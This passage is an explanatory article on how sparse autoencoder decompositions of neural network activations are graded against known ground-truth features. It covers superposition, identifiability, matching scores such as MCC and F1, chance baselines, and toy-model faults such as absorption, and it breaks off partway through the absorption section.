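# Grading unsupervised feature decompositions against known ground-truth features

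## What it means to grade a decomposition with an answer key

An unsupervised feature decomposition splits a neural network's internal activity into simpler parts without specifying in advance what those parts should be. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by studying its internals. There is no official list of correct parts for a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs where they do have a list: on artificial data they made themselves, on models that play chess or Othello, and on narrow language tasks whose workings earlier studies had traced. The list serves as an answer key, which researchers use only to grade the result and not to train the SAE.

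### Activations, features and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then changes that list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these studies, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so it is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

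The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described activations instead as sums of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction in activation space:

$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

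Here $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. For most features on most inputs, $a_i$ is zero.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. If feature directions can overlap slightly, a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature of strength 10 along the first looks like a feature of strength 1 along the second. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

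Superposition makes it hard to recover the features from their sum. With more features than dimensions, the equation above has more unknown strengths than constraints, so infinitely many combinations of strengths give the same activation. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few strengths are nonzero, can narrow these down to one if the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn the directions as well.

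The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that people understand, but a network might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used this last definition and admitted that it is slightly circular. None of the three lets a researcher list the features of a particular model.

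The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, stated it formally with three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, no two directions have a cosine similarity above some small $\varepsilon$, and only a few directions contribute to any one activation. Researchers dispute how much of this holds in real networks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single direction. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because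 its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for one named feature, at one place in one model, on one dataset.

SAEs start from the hypothesis, but they could still be useful if it is only partly true. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if it misses some nonlinear computation.

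### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $f$ of latent activations, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets some entries to zero. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent. A latent has a row in the encoder, which determines when it fires, and a column in the decoder, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder columns form the learned dictionary, the SAE's estimate of the directions $d_i$. The number of latents, called the SAE's width, is usually many times the dimension of the activations. In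 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms, averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, $S(f)$, is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At a fixed width, an SAE that activates fewer latents per input generally reconstructs less accurately, so reducing one term tends to increase the other. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

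Most variants differ in how they keep L0 low. The L1 SAE, the standard early form, penalises the sum of the latent activations, which also shrinks them below their true values. For example, if the true strength is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss $(1 - f)^2 + f$ is smallest when $f$ is one half. In the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, one part of the encoder selects which latents fire and another estimates how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the selection. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and penalises L0 directly. The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues used, needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024),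 instead keeps an average of $k$ latents per input across a batch, so one input may use more than $k$ and another fewer.

Two later designs go further. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents the Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each activation several times, first with a short run of its latents and then with longer ones. This favours general features at the front of the dictionary. The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues picks latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains.

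### Why a language model has no official answer

The loss does not refer to the features that the network actually has. Researchers hope that a sparse and accurate reconstruction will use those features, but it is easy to construct cases where it does not. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could give every activation its own latent, reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing.

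Suppose a model represents "punctuation mark" and "comma" by perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 whenever a comma appears. An SAE with one latent for each direction fires both latents on a comma and incurs an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions fires it at strength $\sqrt{2}$ and has a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the SAE that merges the features has the lower loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trace several common faults of SAEs to this kind of pressure, including general concepts being absorbed into their special cases.

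The parts an SAE finds also depend on its width. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different widths and found that when the width doubled, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same information as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. So two SAEs trained on the same activations can return different lists of parts, and we cannot use the loss to determine which list, if either, is the model's own.

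Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) explain in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that researchers generally can't solve this problem for a language model by comparing both lists with the true features, because nobody knows those features. Finding them is the reason for training an SAE. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which they can compute without knowing the true features. One such metric measures how well a second language model, given a short description of a latent, can predict when it will fire. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers judge new SAE designs by small differences in these scores, so a bad proxy can lead a whole line of research to pursue improvements that aren't real.

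### Labels that train and labels that mark

A probe uses labels as its training signal. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (as French or not French, for example), and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a linearly readable form. It gives no evidence that a method without labels would have found the same direction, because the labels determined that direction.

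An SAE is trained only on unlabelled activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) counted this among its advantages in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Labels are used afterwards, as the answer key. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets on properties that they expected a good SAE to pick up, such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset, they fitted one weight and one offset per latent to predict the label from the latent's value, then recorded the result for the best latent. On GPT-4, these scores improved over the course of SAE training, although the training used no labels. Picking the best latent does use some label information, because the choice among thousands or millions of latents depends on the labels.

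*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes recoverability (whether the method finds a target structure that someone has specified) from interpretability, faithfulness to the model's computation and usefulness on a task. An answer key tests only recoverability, so a latent can fail the test and still be useful for steering a model's output, or pass it and play no part in how the model reaches its answers.

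### Where an answer key comes from

The most direct way to get an answer key is to plant the features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), for example, draws 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each artificial activation, it chooses which features fire and how strongly, then adds up their directions, each scaled by its strength. The SAE receives only the sums. The directions, firing times and strengths are all known exactly. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, so the resemblance to a real network is an assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the test as a lower bound, arguing that an SAE that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work on a language model. But an SAE that passes may still fail on activations with other structure. Even a failure predicts failure on a language model only if the artificial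 data are not harder than real activations in some way the design overlooked.

Board games provide an answer key because a program can apply the rules to a list of moves and compute exactly which piece is on each square. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied language models that had learned chess and Othello only from written lists of moves. The board state is certain, but the directions inside the model are unknown, and it is an inference that the model represents the board at all. That inference is well supported, because the chess model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time and probes can recover the board from its activations.

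That a model represents the board in the same terms as the key is a separate hypothesis, and it can be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe an early Othello study in which linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. An SAE that had correctly recovered the model's features would therefore have scored poorly against a key written in terms of black and white. A low grade is evidence against the SAE when the features were planted, but with a board game it may instead be evidence against the key. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

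A key can also come from a circuit, the set of network components that together carry out a task. Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Makelov and colleagues used the variables in that account as their key: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two appear. Because researchers write the sentences, they know the value of each variable for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues assume that these variables capture everything in the activations that matters for the task, and that the model's intermediate steps divide along the same lines. To test this, they compute a supervised feature dictionary, a set of directions derived from the labels, and check whether it can stand in for the model's own activations. They then use it as a standard for SAEs. A key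 that passes this test still reflects a human choice of concepts, and it covers only one task.

Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, describe a trade-off between toy models and other stand-ins, whose features researchers define in advance, and realistic tasks, which require extensive prior knowledge of a circuit. Researchers can be most certain of the answer key when the activations are most artificial. All such tests raise two questions. The first is how much of a known answer SAEs have recovered and what they have got wrong. The second is whether a good or bad grade on a planted dictionary, a chessboard or a single sentence pattern still holds for a model whose features nobody knows.

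## How learned features are matched and scored against known ones

Grading a learned dictionary against a known one requires a rule for when the two count as the same. The sum $x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$ does not change if the features are renumbered, if a direction is doubled in length while its strength is halved, or if both change sign. No method that works only from activations can tell these versions apart. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) points out that the order and signs remain open even if every direction has unit length. Three features then have $3! \times 2^3 = 48$ equivalent dictionaries.

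*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) treats two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions can be paired one-to-one so that each is a nonzero multiple of its partner. If the directions are the columns of matrices $A$ and $A'$, this means $A' = APD$, where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. In most SAEs, however, the sign of the multiple matters. Their latent activations cannot be negative, so a latent whose decoder direction points opposite to the feature cannot add the feature back.

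### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Reconstruction alone cannot single out a dictionary, because any set of directions that spans the space can rebuild every activation. Sparsity narrows the choice, provided that the directions are distinct enough. Song and colleagues use a requirement called the spark condition. For any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

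The condition fails if, for example, a dictionary contains the directions for "punctuation mark" and "comma" as well as the merged direction halfway between them, because a comma then has two sparse codes. The condition is equivalent to any $2k$ directions being linearly independent. Random directions satisfy it as long as $2k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions, so superposition alone does not violate it.

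The samples must also be varied enough. In a theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a suitable set of $k\binom{L}{k}^2$ activations, each using $k$ of the dictionary's $L$ directions, determines the dictionary up to order and scale if it satisfies the spark condition and the codes reproduce the activations exactly. The formula gives 940,800 activations for 16 directions with three active at a time, and more than $10^{131}$ for 4,096 directions with 25 active.

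Far fewer samples can be enough. Gribonval and Schnass assumed that each feature is active independently with probability $p$, with a strength drawn from a normal distribution, and asked when minimising the total absolute strength would recover the true dictionary. In their result the number of samples grows only about as fast as $K \log K$ for $K$ features. When samples are plentiful, the condition on the directions is

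$$\max_k \sqrt{\sum_{l \neq k} \langle d_k, d_l \rangle^2} \;<\; 1 - p$$

so the more often features fire, the closer to perpendicular their directions must be.

This theorem covers only dictionaries with as many features as dimensions, so it does not apply to superposition. With twice as many features as dimensions, the left side of the inequality is always at least 1, so the inequality cannot hold. The theorem also guarantees only that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss, and there may be other minima where training could end up. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends this local guarantee to dictionaries with more features than dimensions.

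More recent work applies more directly to SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions that apply when the number of features is unknown, as it is for any language model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover all the features, but only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no activation contains more than one active feature, and only if no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

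Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs trained on the same data learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct accurately, directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and features occur in varied combinations. The last condition requires, among other things, that each feature be the only one shared by some pair of activations. Hierarchical features violate this requirement because, for example, two activations that share "comma" always share "punctuation mark" too. The guarantee therefore does not cover a model that represents both. Agreement between two runs also does not show that their features are correct, because both runs can make the same mistake.

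### The best sparse code and the one-step encoder

Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE still has to work out which features are active on each input. The best sparse code is the solution of

$$\min_f \lVert x - Af \rVert \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries in } f$$

Finding the best sparse code exactly is computationally intractable in general. Sparse coding algorithms approximate it by refining the code for each input over many steps, whereas an SAE encoder produces its code in a single step. Statisticians call the encoder's approach amortised inference, because a single function is trained and then reused for every input. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's code falls short of the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to express the best code for every activation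 and training finds it.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-step encoder always has an amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. For the proof, suppose an encoder did recover every sparse code exactly. Before the nonlinearity, latent $i$ receives a sum of contributions from the active features, where $W_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ at strength 1.

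- If feature $i$ is active alone at strength 1, latent $i$ must receive 1, so $W_{ii} = 1$.
- If features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, latent $i$ receives $1 + W_{ij}$. It must still receive 1, so $W_{ij} = 0$.

The encoder cannot cancel all the interference at once. Cancelling it for every pair would make $W$ the identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of features. But every contribution passes through the activation, so the rank of $W$ cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is smaller.

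The theorem rules out exact recovery of every possible sparse code in a single pass. An encoder can still be nearly right on typical inputs, and O'Neill and colleagues stress that their result is compatible with earlier proofs of this. But the theorem undercuts one step in Song and colleagues' case for TopK SAEs. They derive the spark condition from a round trip in which the decoder turns a sparse code into an activation and the encoder returns exactly the same code. No one-step encoder can do this for all sparse codes when there are more latents than dimensions and $k$ is at least 2. A TopK dictionary may well still satisfy the spark condition, but the design does not guarantee it.

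O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder in average correlation with those codes. When the methods had to learn both codes and directions, sparse coding scored roughly 10% higher on each than the SAE, which uses the one-step encoder.

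Nelson and colleagues found a similar gap with 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions. They trained pairs of SAEs that allow negative activations, matched their latents and compared which ones fired on the same inputs. The overlap (shared active latents divided by all active latents) was 0.49 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.91 when an iterative algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the order reversed, with an overlap of 0.63 for the SAEs' encoders and 0.40 for the iterative algorithm. These figures measure agreement between runs rather than correctness, but they suggest that a stronger solver's advantage on planted data may not carry over to a real model.

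### Scores for directions and scores for firing

The scores below compare $N$ known directions $d_i$ with the decoder directions $w_j$ of $L$ latents, all of unit length. The simplest is the best cosine similarity for each known feature:

$$r_i = \max_j \, \langle d_i, w_j \rangle$$

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses this score and counts how many features exceed 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The average of $r_i$ over the known features shows how much of the ground truth the SAE has found. Taking the best-matching known feature for each latent and averaging over latents instead shows how many latents match a known feature. This second average can be perfect even when the SAE has missed most of the known features.

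The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match only one feature:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \, \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\langle d_i, w_j \rangle|$$

Here $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the largest total. Matching the most similar pair first can give a smaller total. Suppose $d_1$ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and $d_2$ has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Taking the 0.9 first leaves $d_2$ with 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm matches $d_1$ to the second latent and $d_2$ to the first, for an average of 0.8.

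Requiring one-to-one matches often makes little difference on real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs trained from different random initializations, and the average cosine similarity is only slightly higher when each feature is matched to its closest counterpart than when the pairs must be one-to-one.

MCC refers to two measurements. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the name to 2016 work on recovering hidden source signals. In that tradition, which *ICE-BeeM* (2020) follows, MCC correlates true and learned strengths across many samples, so it measures the encoder's output. Song and colleagues, and later Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, apply the same matching to directions, which measures the decoder. O'Neill and colleagues report both versions. From here on, MCC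 means the version for directions unless stated otherwise.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score for duplicates. Let $i^*(j)$ be the known feature most similar to latent $j$. Uniqueness is the number of different features that appear as best matches, divided by the number of latents:

$$\text{Uniqueness} = \frac{|\{ i^*(j) : j = 1, \dots, L \}|}{L}$$

None of these scores shows whether a latent fires at the right time. For that, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. They count the inputs on which both are active ($TP$), those on which only the latent is active ($FP$) and those on which only the feature is active ($FN$):

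$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and its latent fires on 150, including 90 of those 100. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1, since a latent that never fired would be right on 99% of the inputs.

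| Score | Average over | Part of the SAE it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine per known feature | known features | decoder |
| Best cosine per latent | latents | decoder |
| MCC (directions) | matched pairs | decoder |
| Uniqueness | latents | decoder |
| Precision, recall, F1 | latents | encoder, after the decoder has determined the match |

Some answer keys contain labels but no directions. Researchers then have to rely on the encoder or on interventions. Examples are the coverage and board reconstruction scores for chess and Othello, and the edit accuracy score for sentence completion.

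A good decoder score does not guarantee a good encoder score. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 never did, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

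One cause of silent matches is that the score uses absolute values. The toy network had placed some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent along one of them has an absolute cosine of 1 with both but can fire for only one. The signed formula of Korznikov and colleagues would count the other feature as missed. MCC also uses absolute values, but it doesn't let one latent match both features. In the poor SAE, another cause was that TopK selected other latents over the matched ones. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small and found one silent latent among seven matches, which are too few to estimate a rate.

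Researchers can also match latents by their encoder weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the encoder and decoder matchings can select the same partner even when both similarities are moderate. Agreement on the partner is therefore weaker evidence than a high cosine similarity.

### A worked example with three directions

Suppose the known features are three perpendicular unit directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and an SAE with three latents has learned $d_1$ twice and $d_3$ once. Each latent matches a known feature perfectly, so the best cosine averaged over latents is 1.0. The best cosines for the known features are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. MCC pairs each latent with a different feature, so one copy of $d_1$ must be paired with $d_2$, at a similarity of 0, and MCC is also 0.67. The latents' best matches are features 1, 1 and 3, so uniqueness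 is 2/3. If each latent fires exactly when its best-matching feature is active, F1 averaged over latents is 1.0, even though the SAE has missed $d_2$.

Other dictionaries separate the scores in other ways:

| Learned directions | Best cosine per latent | Best cosine per known feature | MCC | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1, d_1, d_3$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $d_1, d_2, d_3, d_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
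| $d_1$ only | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averages can also favour the less useful dictionary. Suppose the SAE learns $d_3$ and two mixtures, $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each mixture has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with both $d_1$ and $d_2$, so MCC is 0.80. The dictionary with a duplicate scores 0.67, even though it recovers two features exactly and this one recovers only $d_3$. Counting the features matched above a threshold of 0.8 reverses the ranking, so it helps to report that count alongside the average.

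### What a random dictionary would score

A random dictionary does not score zero, because the SAE gets credit for the best of many latents. The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.036 in 768 dimensions, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) works out for a different purpose. For large $n$ its distribution is close to a normal one, so the chance that a random direction has a cosine above $t$ with a given feature is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $L$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ is roughly $L e^{-nt^2/2}$. The best of them lies near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to 1:

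$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln L}{n}}$$

The approximation gives a chance level of about 0.40 for Korznikov and colleagues, who use 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, and about 0.15 for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who use 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions. Both figures are slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives averages of about 0.35 and 0.13. Raw scores from the two studies are not comparable, because an average best cosine of 0.45 would be close to chance in 100 dimensions but about three times the chance level in 768.

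The chance level is even higher in very small spaces. One test by Song and colleagues has 16 features in 8 dimensions. The formula is no longer accurate at that size, but two random dictionaries have an MCC of roughly 0.6. Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.63 for a standard SAE and 0.97 for a TopK SAE. The standard SAE therefore barely beat chance, although its score appears to show that it recovered more than half of the features.

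Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, derive a formula of the same form for the version of MCC that compares codes, with the number of samples in place of $n$. In one of their tests, random-noise codes with half as many entries as samples scored 0.83. Collecting more samples lowers this floor but not the floor for directions, which depends on the dimension of the activations. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random code's score next to the real one, and the same comparison works for dictionaries.

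The version for codes has another weakness. Joshi and colleagues prove that its score approaches 1 as the true factors become strongly correlated, even if every learned entry mixes several factors. Comparing directions avoids this error, because two features can fire together on nearly every input and still have perpendicular directions.

### What the average leaves out when widths differ

MCC divides by $\min(L, N)$, the number of matched pairs. If the SAE has fewer latents than there are ground-truth features, the unmatched features drop out of the average. This is why an SAE that learned only $d_1$ has an MCC of 1.0 in the example above. Joshi and colleagues found that the version of MCC for codes also stayed at 1.0 when they kept one factor and dropped the rest.

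MCC leaves out many planted features in SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features. An SAE could have a perfect MCC while 12,288 features had no latent. If the average covered all planted features and counted the unmatched ones as zero, an MCC of 0.8 would become 0.2. Uniqueness and F1 leave out the same features because they are averages over latents.

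Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately chose the narrow width because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features, and they want designs whose latents still each track one feature cleanly. Averaging scores over latents suits that aim and allows a fair comparison between SAEs of equal width, but it does not measure what share of the true features an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues instead average over the true features, so every missed feature lowers the score.

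A narrow SAE's MCC mostly measures how well it recovers common features, because the features it misses are disproportionately rare. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 planted features, so at least 90% of the features could not enter the average. When some groups of features were more frequent than others, more than a proportional share of the latents went to the frequent groups.

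If the SAE has more latents than there are ground-truth features, the matching leaves the surplus latents out of the score. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features, and measured an MCC of 0.95 against the planted features but only 0.77 between two training runs. Several latents could match the same feature well, and the runs ended up with different ones. Uniqueness would reveal the surplus, since it cannot exceed 0.5 when there are twice as many latents as features.

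## Small toy models with planted features

Grading is most exact on toy models with two to a few hundred features, all chosen by the experimenter. Models this small do not resemble language models, but a researcher can inspect every latent and work out why training produced it. They have been especially useful for explaining three faults of SAEs: absorption, hedging and the mixing of features caused by a wrongly set L0.

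### Planting features in activations

Signal processing researchers tested methods on planted dictionaries long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. They typically use the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, in which features fire at random with normally distributed strengths. Gribonval and Schnass assumed this model for their recovery theorem. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad, which guarantees that a sparse code is unique if few enough features are active. The limit depends on how much the feature directions overlap. If the largest cosine similarity between any two directions is 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active features.

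Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, brought this kind of test to interpretability in 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as features and made about five active in each sample, with some more common than others. They trained an L1 SAE on the sums of the active features, found each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, and averaged the results.

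This simple method recovered nearly all the planted features for L1 penalties between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, and for SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as there were features. When the penalty was too low, the SAE could reconstruct its inputs well and still recover the features poorly, so the loss could not have replaced a direct comparison with the planted features.

The data were easy because they lacked some dependencies between features. Sharkey and his co-authors tried to include correlated features, but their procedure correlated only the probabilities of firing. Given those probabilities, each feature fired independently, and no feature's firing depended on another being active. Later toy models added such dependencies, and SAEs failed on them even with a handful of features.

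### Training a small network on known features

Elhage and colleagues built a different kind of toy. They did not write down the activations themselves, but trained a small network whose inputs were the known features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. A strength is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

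$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training determines these directions, although the experimenter controls the inputs. A feature can get its own dimension, share dimensions with other features in superposition, or be dropped, which leaves its column with a length near zero.

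Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five in a pentagon.

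The case of two equally important features and one hidden dimension is small enough to work out by hand. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active.

- If the network keeps one feature and drops the other, its best guess for the dropped one is the average, $p/2$. The expected squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$.
- If the network packs the features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, it restores either one perfectly when that feature is active alone. It makes errors only when both are active, and the expected squared error is $p^2/3$.

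Packing has a lower error than dropping a feature whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 57%. At $p = 0.2$, the error is 0.013 for packing and 0.057 for dropping a feature.

The ground truth for this kind of toy model therefore has to come from the trained matrix $W$, not the list of inputs. An SAE trained on the five-feature network that kept only two features could find at most those two. A grader who expected five would penalize it for missing three features that the activations do not contain.

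Planting features directly avoids this problem and gives the experimenter full control over the geometry. Training a network instead has the advantage of producing geometry that a network actually learned. Pairs of features that point in opposite directions are common in these networks but very unlikely among random directions in a large space. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that the neat shapes may be partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

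### Absorption

SAEs have trouble with hierarchies, in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use "starts with S" as the parent and the word "short" as the child. In the fault they call absorption, the latent for "starts with S" does not fire on "short", and the latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

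Sparsity rewards this arrangement. Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, both with strength 1, and let the child fire in 40% of the parent's firings. Whenever the parent is active, the activation is $d_1$ with probability 0.6 and $d_1 + d_2$ with probability 0.4. Two different pairs of latents reconstruct both cases exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
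|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $d_1$ and $d_2$ | $d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$ |
| Latents active for the parent alone | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active for parent and child | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 when the parent is active | $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ | 1.0 |

The reconstructions are equally good, so the SAE with the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. Its parent latent never fires without the parent, which gives a precision of 1, but it misses the 40% of the parent's occurrences in which the child is also present, so recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75. The decoder direction of this latent is exactly right, so a score based on directions would not reveal these misses. The child latent fires at exactly the right times, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child's.

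Chanin and colleagues also prove that an L1 SAE can slide into absorption gradually. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $d_1 - \delta d_2$ | $d_1$ |
| Child latent | $d_2$ | $d_2 + \delta d_1$ |

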